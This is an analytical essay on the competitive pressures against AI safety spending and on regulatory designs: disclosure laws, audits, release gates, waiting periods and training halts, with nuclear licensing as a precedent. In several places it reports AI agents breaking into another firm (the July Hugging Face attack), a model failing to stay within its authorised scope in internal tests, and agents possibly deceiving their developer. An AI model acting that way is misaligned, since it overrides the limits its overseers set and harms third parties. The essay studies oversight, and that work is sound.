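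A company that does more safety work than its rivals mostly loses competitive position rather than money. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, so it could easily pay for more testing. Wang and Soni report that safety used only about 6% of its research computing power in one July week that the company sampled. But if a rival releases a better model while a company is still testing, the company can't buy back the lost time.

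### Evidence that a firm can hold back by itself

Anthropic nevertheless delayed its next model without waiting for a law or for its rivals. On 30 November Amodei announced that pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to copy it, and to improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "substantial" in an industry where the leaders are so close together, and said that the delay would grow if safety had not improved enough by January.

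The company also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News. It began testing a 14-day waiting period for newly trained models that advance the frontier, during which it may not use them to improve the capabilities of later models. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

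Tech Trenches doubts that the delay was much of a sacrifice. No outsider knew the original start date, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The October filing had already mentioned a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay and two more frontier models on 9 November. Staff may still use a new model for security and safety research during the waiting period, and Anthropic decides what counts as such research. These are good reasons to doubt the size of the sacrifice, but Anthropic is unlikely to have invented the delay, because a false prospectus carries legal penalties.

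OpenAI paused training for longer than one might expect of a firm under competitive pressure. Axios reports that Altman said the July attack on Hugging Face forced the company to pause. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning, a stage that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on models meant for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In late September it paused again after further incidents, and the Associated Press reported that it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

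These pauses followed failures of OpenAI's own systems. A company whose agents have just broken into another firm has to reassure customers, officials and possibly courts, so carrying on might have hurt OpenAI more than stopping. The August pause was also short, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra within days of lifting its hold. The September pause is harder to reconcile with premise 2, because OpenAI tied the pause's end to its own safeguards, not to its rivals' actions.

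David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, argued in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces that Anthropic and OpenAI hold a duopoly at the frontier and can slow down whenever they like. He said they would even profit from slowing down, because they face huge legal liability for a damaging cyberattack and the market "already punishes models that behave in unpredictable or unauthorized ways". In terms of the two-firm example, he thinks accidents have already cut the 60 to 35 or less.

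He is probably right about some kinds of safety. A business that lets an AI agent handle its files wants one that obeys instructions, and will pay for it. Anthropic's prospectus says that the market will reward reliable and secure systems, and the "Race to the Top" that Amodei hopes for depends partly on such rewards. But these rewards are for preventing faults that customers notice and suffer from. A customer has much less reason to pay for a precaution against a model helping a stranger to make a weapon. Even with only two firms at the frontier, each has to worry about the other, and in the race model the leader reduces safety because a second team is close behind.

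The stock market's reaction does not settle whether investors reward restraint. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day Amodei announced the delay, WSOC-TV reports. But Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares by that day's close because MSCI was adding them to its indexes. Amodei's essay announcing the delay also said that Anthropic was using Claude to replace outside software with its own, which Mynavi News links to falls in the shares of Salesforce, Adobe and other software companies. Investors may have bought Anthropic's shares because it looked likely to take business from those companies.

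The delays disprove the strongest version of premise 2, that no firm can hold back at all. They fit a weaker version, that a firm can delay by a few weeks alone but not by months unless its rivals do too. The waiting period Amodei wants for every developer is four to six times as long as the one his company is trying alone, which suggests the same limit.

### Why a promise among rivals may not hold

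If one firm can't hold back for long, several might agree to do so together. In the first version of the two-firm example, each firm gets 40 if both keep an agreement to be careful, but a firm that secretly breaks it gets 60. A promise alone does not change these numbers. An agreement is more promising in the second version, where each firm wants to be careful as long as the other is, because it might give each firm confidence that the other will be. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a race model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on dangers from technology. The model includes a similar outcome, called "Trust", in which both sides would prefer to pause but each fears that the other will take advantage.

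Appeals to conscience have not supplied that confidence. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, but Felstead notes that no laboratory paused, and he says this was because none could be sure the others would follow. The failure is not conclusive, because some developers saw little use in a pause at the time. Amodei has written that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers that mattered.

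An agreement also has to define what would break it. OpenAI promised in 2018 that if a safety-conscious project came close to building human-level AI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. A breach would be hard to prove, because firms can disagree about which projects are safety-conscious and how close a project must be for the promise to apply. Anthropic wrote in June that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides.

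Checking compliance is harder still. The New Indian Express compares the problem with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where other countries couldn't detect them from a distance. A data centre that is training a new model looks the same from outside as one that is answering users' questions.

Embedded evaluators could see more than a satellite can. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WSOC-TV. So an outsider with enough access can at least estimate how fast a company is developing its models. But companies have secrets to protect, and thezvi reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators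 the same access as an employee and neither has provided it. Rivals also have to trust the evaluators, and Sacks disputes METR's independence, saying it has close ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

### Antitrust law

Even a clear and verifiable agreement might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain trade, applies to competitors that jointly decide when to develop or sell their products. Courts judge most agreements by weighing their benefits for competition against their harms, but they condemn a few types without hearing the justification, such as agreements to limit output. Felstead argues that a coordinated pause could fall into that group because it takes the form of a promise by competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

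The legal risk depends on how much the companies commit to. Felstead compares versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and others pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but there is also little to stop any of them from continuing. The risk is greatest if the companies sign a formal agreement. Separate contracts between each company and the same auditor are easier to defend, but one firm's failed test still holds back another firm's product. A plaintiff would prove an illegal agreement among competitors by using the same commitments, checks and penalties that would make a pause work.

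A good motive might not protect the companies from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not their customers. But the companies would have to risk years of litigation and damages of three times the loss to find out.

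Existing exemptions, such as the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, offer only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Huijts argues in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that EU competition law may allow companies to discuss common safety standards if they do not make it harder for others to enter the market or expand.

In September Amodei therefore asked for a waiver that would let frontier developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Antitrust specialists were mostly unconvinced. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" and offer a way to organise safety talks until Washington provides real leadership. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson,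 who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", by which he meant that it would protect the leading companies from newcomers. It also quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who said that companies don't need an exemption for genuine work on safety because the law does not prohibit it.

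Kanter and Felstead may both be right, because they have different kinds of cooperation in mind. Warnings between developers about a security flaw or a method of attack are technical information, and the government said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of such information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq adds that the 2014 statement does not necessarily settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. An agreement on pace is the one that would relieve a careful firm of its competitive disadvantage, but it also carries the greatest legal risk. Stanley Woodward, the head of the antitrust division, has offered to meet any frontier laboratory with concerns, but a meeting would not bind the state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, who could also sue.

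Felstead does not want a general exemption either. He would prefer clearer government guidance or, better still, a statute that required frontier developers to stop when a model crossed a set capability threshold. A statute would remove most of the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its competitors. It would also bind developers that refused to cooperate, whereas an exemption would only make it lawful for rivals to agree. Amodei made this point in September when he argued that regulation "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", in a passage quoted by The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*.

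### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September is the broadest voluntary commitment so far. Its six signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the arrangement. The White House's involvement gives the companies a reason to keep their word, because they could lose the president's goodwill if they break it. But that goodwill depends on the president's priorities, and Trump vowed on the same day never to "stifle" AI.

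According to Infocom, Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that one company's withdrawal from voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public. His objection applies even if all the other signatories keep their promises, since one dangerous model may be enough to cause a disaster. A company that withdraws also makes it more expensive for the others to stay, as the two-firm example shows.

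The temptation to withdraw from the accord depends on how much ground a company loses by complying. A company can hire an auditor, set up a committee and still release its models on schedule, so it would gain little by withdrawing. It would lose far more ground under a limit on the speed of development. Two months after Anthropic signed the accord, Amodei asked Congress to impose such a limit by law.

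## Kinds of binding rule and which competitive cost each removes

A law can require AI developers to publish information, hire an auditor, pass a test before releasing a model, wait before using a new model in research, or stop training one. Each of these duties removes a different competitive disadvantage. For example, a law that only requires developers to publish a safety report doesn't remove the disadvantage of delaying a launch to run tests. If two developers both plan to launch on 1 March and only one runs a six-week safety test, that developer still launches six weeks after the other.

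Existing American laws require only disclosure and audits. California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois' SB 315 use almost identical definitions, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, to test for serious risks and reduce them. The strictest rules are only proposals. Anthropic (2026) published a framework for legislation in June, and Amodei outlined five principles for a federal law in November.

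| Law or proposal | Developers covered | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Date in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Those with models trained on more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
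| RAISE Act (New York) | Same thresholds | Similar to SB 53, but with incident reports within 72 hours and registration every two years | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Same thresholds | Similar to SB 53, but with incident reports within 72 hours, yearly registration and a yearly independent audit | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
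| EU AI Act | Those with general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep models secure | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Anthropic's framework (June 2026) | Those with models above 10^25 operations and either $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | Publish a risk report every six months; admit an independent evaluator; report critical incidents within 15 days | Fines that rise with global revenue; possible bans on release | Proposal |
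| Amodei's principles (November 2026) | Companies at or near the frontier | Assess risks, undergo testing, admit embedded evaluators, wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve later ones, match safety to capability | No figure; an authority could block release, training or internal use | Proposal |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard, because developers will operate their frontier models in those states as well as elsewhere in the country. The rules are therefore close to uniform for the leading American firms, as premise 3 requires. They are also mild. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, compared American state bills with foreign rules up to June 2026. It found that the strictest state bills failed, while the more modest ones that became law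 mirror what the industry already does. These laws therefore give little evidence of what would happen if a rule put a large new cost on every firm.

### Disclosure

SB 53 requires a large developer to write and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The developer must also disclose with each new model how far outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, according to *California SB 53* (2025) in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. It must report on the risks of models it uses internally too, but only to the state and in confidence, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

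The law evens out the staff time developers spend on these documents, a small cost for a company with billions in revenue. It also reduces the disadvantage of publishing alarming findings about one's own model, which may frighten customers while a rival that publishes nothing looks safe. thezvi writes that risk reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google often reveal things that are embarrassing for the company or very alarming. If every developer has to publish, a firm can no longer look safer by staying silent.

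But a developer can still avoid embarrassment by testing less. SB 53 requires a developer to summarize the assessments it did under its own framework, but does not specify which tests to run or how thoroughly. Firms that test more thoroughly will probably find more problems to disclose, so the law may even put them at a disadvantage. thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for a determined developer to game.

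The framework creates a similar gap. Developers face a penalty for breaking it, but each one decides what to put in it, so the rule is binding without being uniform. A firm that promises six weeks of testing must do all six, even if a rival promised only two. The careful firm may also lower its own standard, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer could therefore lawfully remove a pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, like the one Anthropic dropped in February. Having to announce the change might deter some firms, but the law does not reduce the competitive disadvantage of keeping the pledge.

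Disclosure has even less effect on timing. A developer may publish its report on the day it releases the model, and SB 53 sets no minimum time for testing. In the example of the two launches, the careful firm still loses its six weeks.

The definition of an incident also determines how much a developer can keep to itself. Under SB 53, loss of control of a model or theft of its weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a federal bill from the office of Representative Lori Trahan, drops that condition for both. The difference could matter for an event like the July attack on Hugging Face, in which nobody is known to have been hurt. The federal bill might require the developer to report such an attack as a loss of control. SB 53 would probably require a report only if the agents had also deceived their developer in a way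 that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

### Independent audits

An audit makes it harder for a firm to claim a precaution it hasn't taken. Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois' SB 315 in early July 2026, and from 2028 it will require large developers to hire an independent third party each year to check their compliance with the law. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call this a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes it as a shift from documents developers write about themselves to independent verification.

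The auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee must not depend on what it finds. It must have access to unredacted documents, and in its report it must assess the developer's internal controls and explain any material departure from the law. The developer then publishes the report with redactions.

A rule requiring audits makes every firm pay for an auditor, but its more important effect is to make cheating easier to detect. Suppose two firms both promise a six-week test and one secretly stops after three. Without an audit, the honest firm falls three weeks behind a rival that nobody suspects. An auditor who reads the rival's records may discover the shortcut.

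However, an Illinois auditor checks compliance rather than safety. Much of the audit covers whether the developer followed the framework it wrote for itself, so a company with an undemanding framework can pass easily. The audit is annual, and developers can release models without waiting for it. The developer also chooses its auditor and may forbid note-taking or copying to protect its secrets. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first, because financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety and AI specialists may have no auditing experience. According to a California Assembly committee, an earlier version of SB 53 delayed its audit requirement until 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law has no audit requirement.

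Under Anthropic's June framework, an evaluator would judge the risk as well as the paperwork. It would examine a developer's most capable models and publish its view of the risk in four areas: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. It would also have to say whether it disagreed with the developer's main conclusions. Anthropic warned that companies might go "evaluator shopping" for whoever would ask the least of them, and suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random in the most serious cases.

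Massachusetts has considered a similar rule that would require independent assessments of catastrophic risk every four months. Anthropic supported it, while OpenAI and Google opposed it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

A 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have made outside certification voluntary. Private bodies approved by the state's attorney general would have certified AI models, and certified developers would have gained a defence in some lawsuits over injuries. The scheme would not have bound firms that stayed out. A careful firm would have been no worse off for joining only if the legal protection was worth at least as much as the time and money certification required.

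Embedded evaluators would see much more than an auditor who comes once a year. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, according to NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026). He argued in September that they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. But evaluators without power over releases can only expose a shortcut. A developer that openly plans a two-week test breaks no promise by running one, and it still launches a month before a rival that tests for six weeks.

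### Release gates

A release gate lets an authority block a model until it passes a test, so every firm has to wait for testing. In the example, both developers would launch in mid-April. If one model failed, its developer would have to fix it while the other model went on sale, so carelessness would delay a firm's launch instead of speeding it up.

None of the three state laws contains such a gate. Illinois does bar large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a fee, according to a version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that preceded the final text. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers matters such as the company's owners and addresses, not the safety of its models.

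The EU AI Act comes closer to a gate on release, though a developer doesn't need approval before it puts a general-purpose model on the market. The European Commission can later ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine it for refusing. A firm that releases too early can therefore win customers before the Commission acts, and it may keep some of them even if it later has to withdraw the model.

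Amodei asked in June for a power to block or reverse releases, but Anthropic's framework offers several options instead of a single design. In one of them, an agency could act if:

- the developer had not published the required reports or completed the evaluations;
- the evaluator was biased or unqualified;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe from a model in use, despite its safeguards.

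The agency could then fine the developer, bar it from releasing more models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

Anthropic also suggests ways to prevent abuse of this power, such as making the agency go to court or barring it from acting on its own judgement of the risk. Both would make undercutting easier. If the agency needs a court order, a developer can keep selling the model while the case continues, although Anthropic would allow temporary orders when a catastrophe is imminent. If the agency can act only on an evaluator's finding, a developer with a lenient evaluator passes. thezvi points out that the major developers already test their models before release, so a new duty to test adds little unless a bad result has consequences. A developer might also train a model to do well on the official tests without making it safer in other ways.

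A rule about release also leaves a developer free to use the model internally. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a release rule that used this definition would not cover internal use. Suppose two firms each hold back a new model for six weeks of testing, but only one uses its model during that time to write code and design experiments. The other firm launches its current model on time but falls behind on the next. According to Mynavi News, Amodei proposed in November that developers assess risks when they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as when they release it.

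### Waiting periods

Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days would limit this internal use for new models that are much more capable than earlier ones. An agency could extend the period, and safety work would be exempt, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The delay would give human researchers time to study the new model before it helped to build its successor.

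A developer that waits alone could be at a large disadvantage. If it finishes a new frontier model every six months, a wait of 60 to 90 days takes up between a third and half of the time when that model could help build the next one, while rivals use their best models all year. Under a common rule, each firm waits the same number of days after its own model is ready, so a firm that is three months ahead should stay about three months ahead.

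Developers could still get around the wait. The exemption for safety work would be the easiest to exploit, because research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. NTV reports that Amodei wants the exemption to be narrow, but someone would still have to decide which experiments it covers. If the wait began only when training ended, a company could use an unfinished version of the model beforehand. It could also make a series of small improvements, none of which counted as a much more capable model. All of this would be hard to detect from outside the company, so the rule would depend on evaluators with access to internal records. Anthropic's 14-day trial may show whether a company can work under such a limit voluntarily, but not whether an authority could enforce it on a company that resisted.

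### Stopping training

The last of Amodei's principles would let an authority stop the training or use of a model that crossed a capability threshold without corresponding improvements in safety and security. He prefers this to a cap on computing power. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and Diario TI notes that he proposes no values for them. The rule would hold every frontier developer to something like the pledge that Anthropic gave up in February. A company with inadequate safeguards would have to stop even if its rivals were close behind.

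Such a rule could change the firms' relative positions. Suppose Firm A reaches the threshold in January and Firm B in May, and neither can have adequate safeguards until June. Firm A has to stop for five months, while Firm B keeps training for four of them. When both resume in June, Firm A has lost its four-month lead. It could have kept some of that lead only by finishing its safeguards sooner.

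The rule would at least keep Firm B from overtaking Firm A, because Firm B would have to stop at the same threshold. This addresses Anthropic's argument that a pause by one company would only change who was in front. But the leader would still lose more than its rivals, which would give it a reason to lobby for a high threshold or to claim that its own model falls just below the threshold.

The authority would also have to learn what a model could do during training, and most of the evidence would come from the developer. A firm that rarely tested its model could cross the threshold and unknowingly keep training. Compulsory tests at fixed points in training would reduce the advantage of testing rarely.

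### The penalty that a rule needs

These duties equalise costs only if firms obey them. In the first version of the two-firm example, a firm gets 40 if both are careful and 60 if it alone is fast, so it gains 20 by breaking a rule that requires care. Let q be the chance that the authority detects and punishes a breach, and let F be the penalty. A firm that cares only about its average payoff will obey, if its rival does, when

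q × F > 20.

If the authority catches one breach in four, the penalty must be above 80, which is twice what each firm gets when both are careful. If it catches one in ten, the penalty must be above 200.

If the penalty is slightly too small, one firm can still undercut the other, which the rule was meant to prevent. Suppose the expected penalty, q × F, is 18. Against a careful rival, a firm gets 60 − 18 = 42 by being fast and 40 by being careful. Against a fast rival, it gets 35 − 18 = 17 by being fast and 20 by being careful. Each firm does best by doing the opposite of the other, so the likely result is one careful firm and one fast one. The penalty makes one firm careful when both would otherwise have been fast, but that firm is now at a disadvantage to a rival that treats the penalty as a business expense.

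Penalties in the American laws are very small compared with the revenue of the largest developers. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue. At that rate, SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million equals about eight minutes of revenue, and the $3 million maximum for repeated violations in New York and Illinois equals about 24 minutes. The EU's maximum of 3% of annual revenue would be about $1.95 billion, or 11 days of revenue.

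The enforcement condition depends on the gain from cheating, which nobody outside the companies knows. If skipping a test let a company of this size launch six weeks early and raised its sales by 5% during those weeks, the company would gain about $375 million in revenue. If the authority caught one such breach in four, the penalty would have to exceed $1.5 billion. The EU's maximum would be enough, but California would have to prove about 1,500 separate violations. If sales rose by 10%, even the EU's maximum would be too small.

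Amendments to California's SB 53 cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a committee analysis by the California Assembly. The vetoed SB 1047 would have capped penalties at 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. For a model that used $1 billion of computing power, those caps would have been $100 million and $300 million.

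A developer may obey a law even if the fines are small, because a public lawsuit over safety could damage its reputation. It is more likely to comply when the duty is easy, such as publishing a report, than when the duty delays a product.

A ban on releases could be more effective than a fine because it takes away the time the developer was trying to save. If skipping a test saves six weeks and the authority catches one breach in four, the ban has to last more than 24 weeks for the developer to lose time on average by skipping it. Under Anthropic's framework, the agency could ban further releases only until the developer corrected the violation. If the correction took six weeks, the developer would save six weeks by skipping the test and lose an average of a week and a half to the ban.

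Better detection would allow smaller penalties. If embedded evaluators caught four breaches in five, the penalty needed in the two-firm example would fall from 80 to 25. Employees can also report breaches. SB 53 protects staff who work on safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation of the law, but amendments to the bill removed protection for contractors. Anthropic's framework would protect both employees and contractors.

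### Above the safety floor

Developers are more likely to exceed a safety floor if customers will pay for the extra safety. Economists have studied the same problem in work on minimum quality standards.

Hayne Leland (1979), in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing*, analysed markets in which sellers know the quality of their products but buyers don't. Buyers will pay only a price based on average quality, which may not cover the best sellers' costs. Suppose three firms offer qualities of 2, 5 and 8 at costs of 1, 4 and 6, and buyers pay a price equal to the average quality on sale. The average is 5, so the best firm can't cover its cost of 6 and leaves. The average then falls to 3.5, the middle firm leaves too, and only the worst remains. If a law bans quality below 5, the average of the other two firms is 6.5, and both can stay in business.

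A minimum standard can therefore keep good firms in a market as well as remove bad ones. But it also removes a cheap option that some buyers may prefer. In Leland's analysis, a minimum standard is more likely to help when buyers are sensitive to quality and see little value in the low-quality product.

But if buyers still can't tell which firms exceed the floor, those firms have a reason to lower their quality to it. In the example, the best firm sells at 6.5 and earns 0.5, while the other earns 2.5. If the best firm cuts its quality to the floor of 5, the price falls to 5 and its cost to 4, so it earns 1 instead of 0.5 and both firms stay at the floor.

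Uri Ronnen (1991) reached a more hopeful result in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, which assumes that buyers can see quality. Two firms choose their quality and then compete on price. They prefer to offer different qualities, because similar products lead to a price war. A minimum standard forces the lower-quality firm to improve, and the higher-quality firm then improves too, to stay distinct. The gap between them still narrows, which strengthens price competition. Buyers gain from both the higher quality and the stronger competition, provided the standard is not set too high.

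Ronnen's model fits AI in one way, since he assumes that firms pay for quality mostly before they sell anything, as developers do with safety research and testing. Customers notice whether an AI agent is reliable, so a minimum standard for reliability could push the best firm to improve further. But they can't see how well a developer tests for hidden faults, so firms may only meet the minimum for testing, as in the example of hidden quality. Neither model covers safeguards that protect strangers rather than customers, where developers are most likely to do only what the law requires.

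Disclosure and audits could help by showing customers which firms do more on safety, but only for the kinds of safety customers will pay for. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to disclose more than the minimum.

### Liability for harm

Liability law could give developers a reason to exceed the minimum standard even when customers don't reward them for it. For example, if an extra safeguard costs $20 million and cuts the chance of a $5 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%, it prevents $25 million of expected harm. A developer that expects to pay for the whole accident will buy the safeguard, but one that expects to pay for half will not, because it would save only $12.5 million.

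Amodei wants careless companies to remain liable even when they obey the new law, which would preserve this incentive. Anthropic's June framework also rejects any safe harbour, a rule that would shield compliant companies from lawsuits. SB 53's duties apply in addition to those under other laws. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have weakened the incentive, because certified developers would have had less reason to pay for precautions that the certifier didn't require.

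Under fault-based liability, a company that took reasonable care pays nothing. Courts often consider industry practice when deciding what is reasonable, so if every developer does only the legal minimum, that minimum may come to look reasonable. Strict liability would avoid this problem by making a company pay for harm even if it was careful. But it would also make developers pay for accidents that no sensible precaution could have prevented, and Amodei wants responsibility to depend on fault.

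An injured person also has to prove that a particular model caused the harm. The victim of a cyberattack may never learn which AI system the attacker used. Safety reports and audits could provide some evidence, but the public can't see all of it. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and the Illinois General Assembly's text does the same for incident reports, unredacted audits and auditors' working papers. A plaintiff might still obtain them through a court, but usually only after starting a case.

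Liability is weakest for the largest accidents, because a developer may be unable to pay for them. Amodei warned in September that misaligned agents could cause damage of hundreds of billions of dollars, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic's reserves might cover part of such a sum, but a smaller developer could pay far less. Damage beyond what a firm can pay costs its owners nothing, so they have no financial reason to prevent it. Compulsory insurance would help, but only up to the limit of the policy.

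Amodei and thezvi both conclude that liability cannot replace regulation. Liability is most likely to make developers exceed the legal minimum for safety when the accidents at issue are small enough for them to pay for and easy enough to trace. It is weaker against catastrophes, so the legal minimum for those would have to be high enough even if no developer exceeded it.

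## Nuclear licensing as a precedent

The United States already regulates nuclear power with rules that have only been proposed for AI. A company needs a federal licence to build and run a reactor, government inspectors work at the plant, and the regulator can shut it down. The industry's history gives some evidence of whether firms can afford strict precautions when every operator has to take them. It also includes cases in which a regulator had strong powers but did not use them in time.

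### How licensing works

The federal government licensed nearly all of today's reactors in two steps, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the agency in charge of reactor safety. A company first applies to the NRC for a construction permit. The application covers the design, the site, hypothetical accidents, and the features that would prevent or limit them. NRC staff check the design against the regulations and study the plant's environmental effects. An independent group of experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, also reviews the application, and a three-member board holds a public hearing.

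To get an operating licence, the company then submits a second safety report with the final design and the operating and emergency procedures, and the staff and the advisory committee review the plant again. A company can therefore spend billions of dollars on a reactor before knowing whether it may run the plant. In 1989 the NRC added a combined licence, which authorises construction and specifies in advance the tests the finished plant must pass. The reactor may start only after the NRC verifies the results.

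An operating licence includes technical specifications, the limits within which the plant must run. For example, an operator may have 72 hours to repair a broken emergency cooling pump before it has to shut down the reactor. Because the licence sets the limit beforehand, nobody has to negotiate over it while the pump is broken. The capability thresholds that Amodei proposed for AI would work similarly, but a model's capabilities are far harder for an inspector to measure than pumps, pressures and temperatures.

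Resident inspectors check a nuclear plant from day to day. NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Damage* (2002) mentions two at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. Resident inspectors resemble the embedded evaluators proposed for AI, except that they work for an agency that can order a plant to shut down and keep it closed. After Davis-Besse's owner reported severe corrosion in March 2002, the NRC (2002) told it to obtain approval before restarting the reactor.

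The NRC has less freedom to impose new requirements on a plant it has already licensed, a step known as backfitting. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Backfitting* section normally requires it to show that a change would substantially increase public protection and that the increase justifies the cost. The NRC can skip this test to make a plant comply with existing rules, to ensure "adequate protection" of the public, or to redefine what counts as adequate.

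These limits came out of a long dispute. In 1986 GAO, the audit office of Congress, wrote that the NRC needed to define backfits more precisely and have a senior official approve each one before utilities had to comply. A federal appeals court ruled against an early version of the rule in 1987 because it improperly let the NRC consider economic costs, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987). The NRC amended the rule the next year. Plants must now reach the adequate level of protection regardless of cost, though the NRC can weigh cost when deciding whether to require more.

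The distinction mattered after the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011. The NRC ordered some American plants to install reliable vents for their containment structures and classed this as necessary for adequate protection. When it later required vents that would also work during a severe accident, it had to show that the extra safety justified the cost.

### Who paid for the precautions

American nuclear power was a poor test of the competition argument for most of its history, because most utilities, like Diablo Canyon's owner, could pass approved safety costs on to customers who had no other supplier. The federal rules were binding and nearly uniform, but even without them, an operator that took an expensive precaution would have lost few customers. A good safety record from that period could be due to the rules, the guaranteed income or both.

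State commissions, which set electricity prices, could refuse to let utilities charge customers for some spending, and did so more often after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. When a commission refused, the utility lost money, but no rival took its customers.

### Reactors in competitive markets

From the late 1990s many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent power companies. The new owners sold electricity at market prices, without captive customers to cover their costs, but still had to follow the NRC's rules. The sales were therefore close to an experiment in removing guaranteed income while keeping the safety rules.

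Some policymakers feared that the buyers would neglect safety. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) tested this by comparing the change in safety at the reactors that were sold with the change at those that utilities kept, which accounts for national trends that affected both groups. For example, if yearly incidents fell from ten to six at the sold reactors and from ten to eight at the others, this method would attribute a fall of two to the sales.

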